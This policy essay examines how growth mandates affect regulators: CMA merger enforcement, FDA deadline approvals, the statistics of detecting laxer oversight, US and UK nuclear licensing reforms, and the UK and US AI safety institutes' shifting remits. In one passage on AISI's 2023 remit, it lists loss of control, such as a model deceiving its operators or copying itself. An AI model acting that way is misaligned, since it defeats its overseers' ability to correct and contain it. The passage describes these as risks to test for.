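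Part of the fall in cases comes from companies' growing use of informal briefing papers, most of which the CMA answers with a letter saying it has no further questions. Macfarlanes reports 217 such papers in 2025/26, compared with 39 in 2017/18. But if this process removes the easy deals, a larger share of those that reach phase 1 should raise serious concerns, and that share fell. Compass Lexecon's *UK Mergers* (2026), drawing on conversations with competition specialists, similarly concludes that the CMA now leaves alone some briefing papers it would probably have followed up before. It also reports that the number of significant interventions in 2025 was the lowest in 20 years, which the consultancy does not think the level of merger activity can explain.

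Several other changes happened at about the same time. New legal tests came into force in January 2025, including an exemption for mergers in which no party has UK turnover above £10 million. Companies have also had more success in arguing that a failing business would have left the market anyway. The share of CMA investigations that ended with the deal blocked or abandoned had also been unusually high. Frontier Economics calculates that it was 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024, compared with 2 per cent for the European Commission. Some decline might therefore have come without any pressure from ministers.

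The CMA may also have started approving mergers with conditions instead of blocking them. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, has promised "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Lawyers disagree about whether the CMA still prefers structural remedies, such as selling a business, to promises about future conduct. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update* says that new guidance drops this preference. Macfarlanes thinks the preference survives and found no new remedies based on conduct after an early case in the oil equipment industry. The phase 2 figures show little sign of a shift from blocking deals to imposing conditions, since the number of deals cleared with remedies fell along with everything else.

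The kind of merger that the CMA stopped pursuing also fits a general retreat under political pressure better than obedience to the text of the steer. The steer told the CMA to consider what foreign authorities were already doing, which should mainly have reduced its interest in global deals. Dubowitz and Pritchard (2026), in *Merger outcomes before and after the ‘CMA reset’*, studied the 344 most consequential merger outcomes from 2003 to 2025. But they found a sharp decline in 2024–25 that was steepest for deals involving British companies, and the result held for 2025 alone. They also raise the sacking of the chair as an obvious possible explanation.

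The CMA's decisions on AI partnerships cannot show whether the steer changed enforcement, because the five best-known ones all came before it. In 2024 the CMA decided that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with Mistral or Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and it cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff. In March 2025, after the change of chair, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI also fell outside its merger powers. Four of the five decisions depended on whether the arrangement counted as a merger at all, so they are weak evidence of how much harm the CMA would tolerate.

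The CMA probably became less willing to intervene, and the change began before it received formal instructions. It still blocks some mergers, and in early 2026 it ordered Aramark to undo its purchase of Entier, another offshore caterer, after finding that the two held more than half the market. The change is clearest in the cases that never reach a decision, which are also the hardest to challenge. Compass Lexecon points out that there is no effective way to contest a decision not to investigate, whereas a company can appeal against a prohibition, as Spreadex did.

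### Drug approvals just before a deadline

None of the British evidence links a mandate to later harm. The closest evidence comes from research on American medicines, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs under time pressure and the dangerous ones later become known. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to fund reviews, and in return the FDA has worked to target times, which are now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Missing the targets puts future funding at risk. Average approval times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so patients got new treatments more than a year sooner.

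In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined the safety of drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. Their corrected figures covered 314 drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

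In a later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed that FDA decisions pile up just before the deadline. Drugs approved at the last moment went on to have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts than other drugs. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested a reason. Staff settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks in the last stage of a review, and they may give this work too little attention when time is short.

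The FDA disputed the data from the start. It could not reproduce the 2008 figures, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the unusual drugs are those approved at other times. Carpenter admitted errors but said the FDA's records also contained some, and he stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

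The approval dates matter because few of the drugs were dangerous. The revised percentages represent about 13 dangerous drugs approved near the deadline and 11 approved at other times. If only four of the 13 were misdated and belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli make similar complaints about the 2012 study. They found several clear errors in its data and argue that it left out obvious confounders, other factors that could produce the same pattern. One possible confounder is how difficult a drug is to review. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and need all the available time for one with worrying side effects, in which case the drugs approved at the deadline would turn out to be more dangerous even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues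 tried to account for such differences by matching similar drugs, but they accept the usual limits on inferring causes from observational data.

The finding is therefore plausible but unproven. The explanation of the incentives is more secure. Deadlines, like the ministerial reviews of British regulators, make slowness easy to see and penalise, while the damage from a poor decision emerges slowly, if at all. This imbalance matters less if the regulator has enough staff to meet its deadlines, which the drug companies' fees were meant to pay for.

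### The study that is missing

The government could learn much more by comparing regulators under the growth duty with regulators outside it. Most of the covered regulators came under the duty in 2017, and Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat came under it in 2024. In a difference-in-differences study, a researcher could measure how each regulator's decisions changed after that date, then subtract the change over the same period at regulators the duty did not cover.

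Suppose that regulators with a growth duty attached safety conditions to 40 per cent of their approvals before 2017 and 30 per cent afterwards, while the share at regulators without the duty fell from 40 to 36 per cent. The duty might then explain six points of the ten-point fall, since the share fell by four points even without it. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the duty, so the estimate depends heavily on which regulators are used for comparison.

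Gaps in the duty's coverage allow some good comparisons. The Health and Safety Executive enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act in factories and on building sites, while local councils enforce it in most shops and offices. The duty applies to the Executive but not to the councils. Ofcom allows a comparison within one organisation, because its telecoms and online safety work came under the duty in 2024 but its competition powers did not. Both areas share the same leaders and budget, but a new attitude in one team could easily spread to the other. Welsh environmental regulation could serve as a comparison for England, but Scotland would be a poor choice because it passed its own growth duty in 2014.

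The researcher should record refusals, bans and formal enforcement notices, as well as the milder measures that regulators use more often. A fall in enforcement could mean either that regulators had stopped pursuing trivial risks or that they had begun to ignore serious ones. Accidents, recalls and complaints in later years would help to show which had happened.

The comparison would have to deal with several confounders:

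- **Anticipation.** The government announced its plan for a duty in December 2012, more than four years before it took effect, so some regulators may have changed early. The baseline should start before the announcement.
- **Other reforms.** From 2015 to 2023 the government also had targets for cutting the cost of regulation to business.
- **Money and events.** Council budgets fell sharply during the 2010s, while Brexit, the pandemic and the energy crisis changed some regulators' work far more than others'.
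- **Changes in applications.** If companies expect an easier regulator, they may submit riskier products. The refusal rate could then stay the same while the standard fell.
- **Selection.** Ministers chose which regulators to cover, and may have picked those they already considered obstructive.

Researchers also could not separate the effect of the 2024 extension from that of the Prime Minister's letter of December 2024 in any later change in enforcement. The letter reached Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat only seven months after the extension took effect, and it also went to regulators outside the duty, including the CMA. The 2017 group is larger and has a longer record, so it offers a better chance of finding out whether the duty changes enforcement.

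### Why refusal counts are not enough

Even a perfect comparison would struggle to detect a change in refusals, because they are rare. Suppose a regulator refuses 5 per cent of applications, and a growth duty lowers the rate to 4 per cent. One dangerous product in five that the regulator would once have stopped might now reach the public. Researchers normally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is real (the power of the study) and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The number of decisions they need in each group is approximately:

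n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The first bracket reflects the chosen significance and power, the second measures how much refusals vary by chance, and the last is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small change in the refusal rate requires a very large sample.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, so it underestimates the sample needed when one chief executive or scandal can affect everything a regulator does in a year. If each regulator contributes 1,000 decisions, and decisions at the same regulator have a correlation of only 0.01, a simple comparison between two groups of regulators needs about 11 times as many decisions as the formula gives, or some 74,000 in each group.

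Companies release only a handful of frontier models a year. An oversight body that judged six a year would need more than 1,100 years to reach 6,700 decisions. Even a much larger change would take too long to detect. If the body refused half of all models before it received a growth duty and a quarter afterwards, a study would need about 55 decisions from each period. That would require nine years of records before the duty and nine after, and the models from the last year would have almost nothing in common with those from the first.

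It makes more sense to measure what happens before a refusal. Each frontier model could produce dozens of requests, tests and conditions, and these can change long before the final decisions do, as the case review meetings did at the CMA. Four measures would be particularly useful:

- **Conditions imposed.** A body might approve the same share of models as before but ask for weaker safeguards, such as monitoring after release where it once required a fix beforehand. The record should include how demanding each condition was as well as the number.
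- **Evidence requested.** If reviewers ask for fewer tests, or accept a developer's own results where they once wanted independent ones, the standard of proof has dropped even though no rule has changed.
- **Applications withdrawn.** A developer that expects a refusal may withdraw the model or delay it, and the official figures would then show no refusal at all. The body should note what concerns it had raised by that point, including in informal conversations.
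- **Time taken.** Faster decisions are welcome if the work has become more efficient. They are a warning sign if approvals bunch just before a deadline, or if the time saved comes from the final stage, when reviewers settle the safeguards.

Measures of quantity also need fewer cases than yes-or-no outcomes. If the average number of independent tests per model fell by half a standard deviation, a moderate change, researchers could detect it with about 63 models from before the duty and 63 from after. For a body that sees six models a year, that is still more than ten years of records on each side, so researchers would also have to read individual cases closely.

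An experiment could produce results sooner. The body could give the same invented safety case to a large group of qualified reviewers and attach a growth steer to half the copies, chosen at random. If reviewers who saw the steer asked for less evidence or approved the model more often, the steer would be the likely cause. Reviewers may be bolder with an invented case than with a real company waiting for an answer, so the experiment could miss some of the pressure they face in practice.

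Any comparison over time requires records from before the duty begins. The government missed the chance to collect them in 2017, but it has another chance because Parliament has not yet passed the stronger duty in the Regulating for Growth Bill. The regulators on the government's list could start recording conditions, evidence requests, withdrawals and decision times now, at little cost.

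## What happened when nuclear safety regulators were told to support growth?

Some people want frontier AI to be regulated the way nuclear power already is, where a company must submit a safety case and get the regulator's agreement before it starts building a reactor. Since 2024 the American and British governments have pressed their nuclear regulators to give more thought to the benefits of nuclear power. The changes are too recent to have affected accident figures, but they show which parts of a strict safety regime a government tries to loosen first.

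### A new mission for the American regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1974 to take over safety regulation from the agency that also promoted nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, partly reversed that separation. It gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. According to Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024), this was perhaps the biggest change in the Act, and the most controversial.

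On paper the change was modest, because a limit that people need for their protection is not an unnecessary one. The Act also kept the new wording consistent with the NRC's older duty to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety (clause reproduced in Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, stressed in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had neither changed the agency's independence nor expanded its authority. Another NRC paper gave the Act a stronger reading, saying that the agency should keep nuclear energy's strategic importance in mind while it carried out its safety mission.

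In January 2025, the NRC approved a new mission statement, under which it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). The old statement, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, gave the purpose of licensing as adequate protection, a standard that an applicant could fail. The new statement has no equivalent, but the standard remains in the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC can still refuse a reactor for failing to meet it. Approving a safe reactor now plainly fits the mission, but an engineer who refuses an unsafe one has to rely on the word "safe" to argue that the refusal does too.

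### Executive Order 14300

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. His main evidence was that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The second figure partly undercuts his argument, because licensing cannot be the whole explanation if the NRC authorised reactors that never entered service.

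Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This goes further than Congress's instruction not to obstruct nuclear power unnecessarily, although the President presented it as what Congress had directed. When making licensing decisions, the NRC must consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety, health and the environment. This requirement resembles a British duty to have regard to growth. The order must operate within existing law and gives nobody a right to sue, so a company that failed to get a licence could not enforce the order in court.

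The deadlines are firmer. The NRC must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. Reviews of new reactors could previously take five years, according to *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026). The NRC can pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. It charges applicants by the hour for reviews, which the President believes rewarded slowness. The order therefore enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can recover.

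Unlike an American developer of a frontier model, the company cannot go ahead when the time runs out. The deadline instead puts pressure on the regulator's staff, much as the drug deadlines did at the FDA. The order also requires rules that let a "reasonably diligent applicant" complete the process successfully in the time allowed. This is a fair promise if it means a prompt answer, but it would be dangerous if it meant a licence, because a diligent company can still have an unsafe design.

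The order also affects the evidence that the NRC uses. Regulators generally assume that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. This assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, supports the American rule that companies should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The President called both the model and the rule flawed and told the NRC to consider fixed limits. Under a fixed limit, a reviewer could not ask a company that already met the limit to reduce doses further merely because doing so was cheap.

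Outside scrutiny also shrinks. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, must shrink to its legal minimum size and focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC must cut staff, although teams that license new reactors may grow.

### What the NRC has finished

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue all its final rules. In March officials said they were on target, with 21 proposed rules due by July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). At least three rules were final by late 2026:

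- **Procedure.** In November 2025 the NRC rescinded some rules of practice that it considered inconsistent with statute or duplicative, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).
- **Hearings.** The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May, loosened the format of the hearings that the agency has to hold in licensing cases.
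- **Designs that the government has tested.** In October 2026 the NRC announced a faster route for applicants who can use data from reactor programmes at the Departments of Energy and Defense.

The third rule matters most for safety. The President wanted the NRC to look only at risks from the new use of a design and not to revisit risks the other departments had dealt with. According to Fletcher, the final rule still requires applicants to show that they meet the NRC's requirements and to identify any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC therefore seems to have kept more discretion than the order's wording suggested.

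A broader proposal, on reactor licensing, decommissioning and the oversight of working plants, was running late. The White House's regulatory office now reviews the NRC's rules before publication, which causes some of the delay in nuclear regulation. By 1 September it had held this proposal for 46 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The public still had to comment, the NRC had to answer the comments, and the White House had to review the rule again, all within 12 weeks if the agency was to meet the deadline. The same office had held a minor rule on credit ratings for 358 days.

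The NRC has also approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt plant at Oak Ridge for the Tennessee Valley Authority. It is a boiling-water reactor, a type that American regulators have known for decades, so the approval is weak evidence of whether standards have fallen.

Faster licensing has support well beyond the President. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that a House committee unanimously passed six bills in September on hearings, staffing, independent technical review and related matters. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the full House passed four nuclear bills in November. Finan sees the NRC's capacity for timely reviews as an unsolved problem. An agency with fewer people and shorter deadlines has to become more efficient or check less, and outsiders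 may be unable to tell which it has done for years.

### The Fingleton taskforce

Keir Starmer, then Britain's Prime Minister, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025. John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, led it and delivered 47 recommendations that November. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributes much of the expense to a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success".

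He blames ministers and companies as well as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety. He says ministers are slow to decide, and companies with little competition have weak reasons to cut costs. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper way of building in modules because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked about it.

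His most detailed evidence concerns a radiation target. The Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. The linear no-threshold model puts the added risk of death at 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Dividing one by the other gives the dose at which inspectors stop pressing for improvement:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year

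The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. ONR's defenders reply that its dose target does not bind companies and that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that inspectors and companies both treat it as a standard to meet. ONR also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

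This caution can be expensive and bring only a tiny benefit. During the assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv a year, then under the same model the filters would have lowered a person's annual risk of death by about one in 200 million. Inspectors also challenged the position of the design's spent fuel pool. One proposed alternative needed a 230-metre ramp, but the inspectors eventually accepted the original layout.

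These examples are persuasive but hard to check. Fingleton did not publish the evidence for his case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so ONR's side of each dispute is mostly missing. The case studies also don't show how much of Britain's high cost comes from regulation. The government itself points out that work at Hinkley Point C began 22 years after Sizewell B started up in 1995, and that much of the skilled workforce retired or left in between.

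### Tolerable and proportionate risk

British law requires companies to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Fingleton thinks the nuclear industry has focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". He wanted ministers to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. He also wanted them to direct that any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level counts as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" why it should not. For small risks, this would move the burden of proof from the company to the regulator.

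His proposal on proportionality bears more directly on the regulator's power to refuse a project. At present a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Fingleton would replace this with a list of factors, including whether the precaution might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. If a reactor would be safe only with a containment system so expensive that the owner would abandon the project, requiring the system amounts to refusing the reactor. Under Fingleton's test, the loss of the reactor would count against requiring the system. The regulator could still require it, because the likelihood and scale of an accident would also count.

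Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the new test to have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry, because the test comes from general health and safety law. Inspectors also apply that law to robots in warehouses.

Fingleton also proposed a five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation to take the final decision on major questions. At present, a nuclear project needs several approvals, and any one of them can halt it. The commission's primary duty would be both to protect workers and the public and to enable the deployment of nuclear technologies, while speed, cost and innovation would be secondary. In the meantime, ONR and the Environment Agency would appoint people to challenge "overly conservative" decisions on important projects. He did not propose anyone to challenge decisions that were too lenient, although those mistakes do the most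 damage.

### The government's response

The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but changed some of the most important ones. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers kept the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the existing framework for judging tolerable risk. They asked an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026. They also chose to define "grossly disproportionate" in law instead of dropping it at once, and promised that any option would maintain protection for workers and the public.

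The document is inconsistent about ONR's role in growth. Its summary announces a statutory objective to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security, but a later passage refers only to "the ability to consider" those factors. The second version is much weaker, so the wording of the legislation will matter a great deal.

The government announced the legislation, the Nuclear Regulation Bill, in May 2026. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), ministers had revealed very little of its contents by July. The bill should create the new Commission, which the government wants fully working by summer 2028. The government's version of the Commission would settle matters on which regulators cannot agree. This could still remove a regulator's veto, because the Commission might overrule one that objected alone.

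| Issue | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of nuclear power | NRC must consider them | Government has promised legislation |
| Time limit | 18 months to decide on a new reactor | Two-year target for design assessments |
| Linear no-threshold model | NRC must reconsider it | Government keeps it |
| Outside check on decisions | Smaller advisory committee | New Commission above the regulators |

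Progress has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR had consulted from July to September on new safety assessment principles, with the final version expected in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). ONR was therefore rewriting its guidance before ministers had settled how much risk the country should accept. The government still planned to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026).

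ONR has changed its methods without waiting for the Bill. In September it told the Chancellor that it had issued new guidance to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, and had set up a forum of chief executives to tackle behaviour that causes delay, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Mike Finnerty, its chief executive, promised to be "unwavering on safety". He was writing in reply to a minister who had asked for cultural change, so his letter is better evidence of what ONR is trying to do than of how it will treat a reactor whose safety is in doubt.

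### Waste or erosion?

The case for reform is strongest where engineers can measure what a precaution achieves. Leaving out the filters in Fingleton's example would not meaningfully reduce anyone's protection, and the money could prevent more harm elsewhere. Refusing or delaying reactors also harms people, which a regulator overlooks if it considers only radiation. Fingleton calculates that one Hinkley Point C reactor could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, along with some of the illness that burning gas causes.

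A growth mandate can therefore serve safety in a broad sense. Companies can also save money under the existing rules by challenging the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme after it pressed for more proportionate earthquake protection and the regulator agreed. This example weakens the case for new law, because existing law already allowed the cheaper option.

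Opponents fear that the reforms will weaken safety protections as well as reduce paperwork. In *Regulations & Accidents*, Sophie Bolt (2026), who leads the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, points to Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the reason strict rules exist. These accidents show why nuclear regulation must be strong, but they don't show that every current rule contributes to safety, and Fingleton's examples suggest that some do not.

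The design of the reforms offers a better argument for the erosion reading. The British government will improve pay for specialist regulators only if their organisations also change their culture. It has some reason for this condition, since higher pay alone would not fix slow decisions. But the pay of the specialists ONR needs to reject a weak safety case will then depend on whether ministers believe ONR has become less cautious. Someone from the energy department, which wants more reactors, chairs the panel that holds regulators to account for the reforms. In the United States, the President has reduced the role of independent reviewers while also shortening the time allowed for decisions. Each of these changes makes it a little harder for a regulator to act on its safety standards, though none lowers the standards themselves.

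The radiation targets have less bearing on refusals than the attention they get suggests. ONR stops pressing for lower public doses at 0.02 mSv a year, but it would consider shutting down a plant only above the legal limit of 1 mSv, which is 50 times higher. A government could raise the lower figure several-fold without changing when ONR would consider a shutdown. Fingleton's proportionality test would affect decisions in the wide range between the two figures, where inspectors negotiate over precautions and a firm demand can end a project.

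### The refusal that nobody has tested

Under the new rules, neither country's regulator has yet refused a reactor that the government wanted. Approvals and shorter reviews do not show whether regulators have become more efficient or less strict, because either change could produce them.

In a hypothetical example of a real test, a company applies to the NRC to build a reactor cooled by liquid metal. In the fifteenth month, reviewers notice that the company tested its leak detectors at only half the reactor's operating temperatures. The missing tests would take a year. The company answered every question on time, and the reviewers asked this one late because they were short of staff, so the NRC may not be able to pause the review deadline.

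The NRC could lawfully refuse, since it has no reasonable assurance that the detectors work. It could also license the reactor on condition that the company finishes the tests before starting it up. That would be sensible if the tests were likely to succeed and the company could replace the detectors cheaply. If a failure would mean redesigning the cooling system, the condition would only postpone the dispute until the company had spent billions of dollars. Executive Order 14300 also requires strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes during construction. A regulator that refused in these circumstances would show that it was still willing to enforce safety requirements, while one that granted the licence would need good engineering reasons.

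### How far the comparison carries to AI

Engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail, and the industry has decades of operating data. Neither is true of frontier models. Nobody can repeat Fingleton's calculation for a model, because there is no unit of dangerous capability and no agreed figure for how many deaths each unit would cause. His strongest argument, that some precautions add almost no safety, depends on measuring how much they add. An AI regulator might also demand useless precautions, but neither it nor the developer could easily prove they were useless.

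A growth mandate would also have different effects in AI because comparable measurements are missing. British nuclear inspectors stop asking for improvements at a dose far below the one at which they consider closing a plant, so a government can reduce excess caution between those two doses without changing the limit. An AI regulator has no such range. It would have to judge each model as a whole, so a general instruction to be less cautious would affect its decisions to refuse models as directly as its paperwork.

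Nuclear power and AI also start from different rules. Nuclear reformers are loosening a system that requires the regulator's approval in advance, and that requirement gives the public some protection even if reviewers are under pressure. In the United States and Britain, a developer can normally release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Raising standards with each new design is also easier to justify for AI, because each generation of frontier models is more capable than the last, whereas Fingleton objects that nuclear standards rose with no clear link to greater risk. An 18-month review would be of little use for a frontier model, because the developer may have replaced the model before the regulator reached a decision.

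The nuclear experience is a better guide to how institutions behave. Fingleton says British safety cases grew so long and technical that people could no longer see what mattered, and that consultants wrote many of them to satisfy regulators. He wants them to become working documents for the people who run the plant. AI companies could make the same mistake much earlier, since outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used one of its safety cases to make a decision. AI companies may also guess what a regulator wants instead of asking, as the nuclear company did over modular building, and then blame the regulator for the cost.

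Fingleton believes his diagnosis applies to other sectors, and HM Treasury cited his findings on risk aversion in September 2026 when it announced wider reforms to major infrastructure projects. If ministers apply those findings to AI, they will face the question of how much risk is tolerable. They missed their own deadline for answering it on nuclear power, despite having decades of data and an existing scale of radiation doses.

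## How did the UK and US AI safety institutes come to serve security and national advantage?

The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States lack the statutory protection that the NRC had. Congress had to pass an Act before the NRC rewrote its mission, and the agency's older safety standard survived in another statute. Governments announced both institutes in November 2023 without legislation, and in 2025 later governments renamed them and changed their priorities, also without legislation. Neither institute has ever had the power to refuse a model. But their remits affect which dangers each government looks for, and when the US government stopped a frontier model in June 2026, its technical institute had little say in the decision.

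### The remits of 2023

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, carry out research and share what it learned. Its early tests would cover four subjects:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone commit a cyberattack or build a weapon
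- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards against attack
- loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

Ministers also said that AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It would be valuable because it could test models "independent of commercial pressures", at a time when companies conducted most evaluations internally and nobody outside could verify them.

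In the paper, ministers already expected safer AI to lead to wider use of AI, and they wanted the institute to increase Britain's stake in an important technology. But they treated these national benefits as a result of good safety work and did not give AISI a separate duty to produce them.

American officials were less specific. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study emerging risks. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, also spoke of making the United States a global leader in AI.

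The US institute worked on national security before its name changed. It set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group addresses national security concerns and strengthens American leadership in AI innovation. The later changes to both institutes therefore built on aims they already had.

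### Britain changes the name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

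The UK government put growth in the title of its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and argued that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead more businesses to use it. Ministers had made much the same argument in 2023, but they now presented growth as a reason for the reform rather than a hoped-for result. They did not tell AISI to consider growth when testing models, and the UK growth duty does not bind it.

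The government announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same release. Its Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from AISI, would work with the company on using AI in public services and scientific research. Ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers. AISI would keep testing Anthropic's models while another part of government relied on the company for help with growth.

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. There is some evidence that AISI has remained independent of its partners. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos, the document that describes their testing, lists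 several vulnerabilities that AISI found. AISI was evidently still looking for faults in a partner's products, although Anthropic decides what its system card contains.

Other critics thought the institute had abandoned half its work. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that it would stop watching for harm to society and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Meyer that the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Kyle had said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from its remit.

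Kyle (2025) answered some of this ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He explained that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition to fund ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. Loss of control therefore remained a government concern, though the press release had not mentioned it.

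### What AISI has published since

AISI's later work mostly supports Kyle. The AI Security Institute lists research on safeguards, alignment and control among its activities. Alignment means making a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and control means preventing it from doing harm even if its aims are wrong. Research on both suggests that the institute has not abandoned its work on loss of control. It has also published a Frontier AI Trends Report and a study in *Science* of how well conversational AI persuades people.

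The persuasion study is not clear evidence that AISI still works on harm to society. The 2023 paper listed persuasion under both dual-use capabilities and effects on society, so the subject fits a security remit just as well. The trade body techUK (2025) described the institute's May 2025 research agenda as covering "societal impact", but this wording closely follows a passage in the founding paper and may simply have been carried over from it.

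The clear loss is the government's main source of independent tests for bias. This doesn't necessarily mean Britain has become more willing to accept biased models, because AISI could not have refused one before 2025 either. But if a later Parliament created a power to refuse models, officials would have years of evidence on cyberattacks and weapons and much less on discrimination, which would make it harder to defend refusing a model for discrimination.

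### America changes the task

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, so the statement was more a signal to staff and companies of the new attitude than a change in the law.

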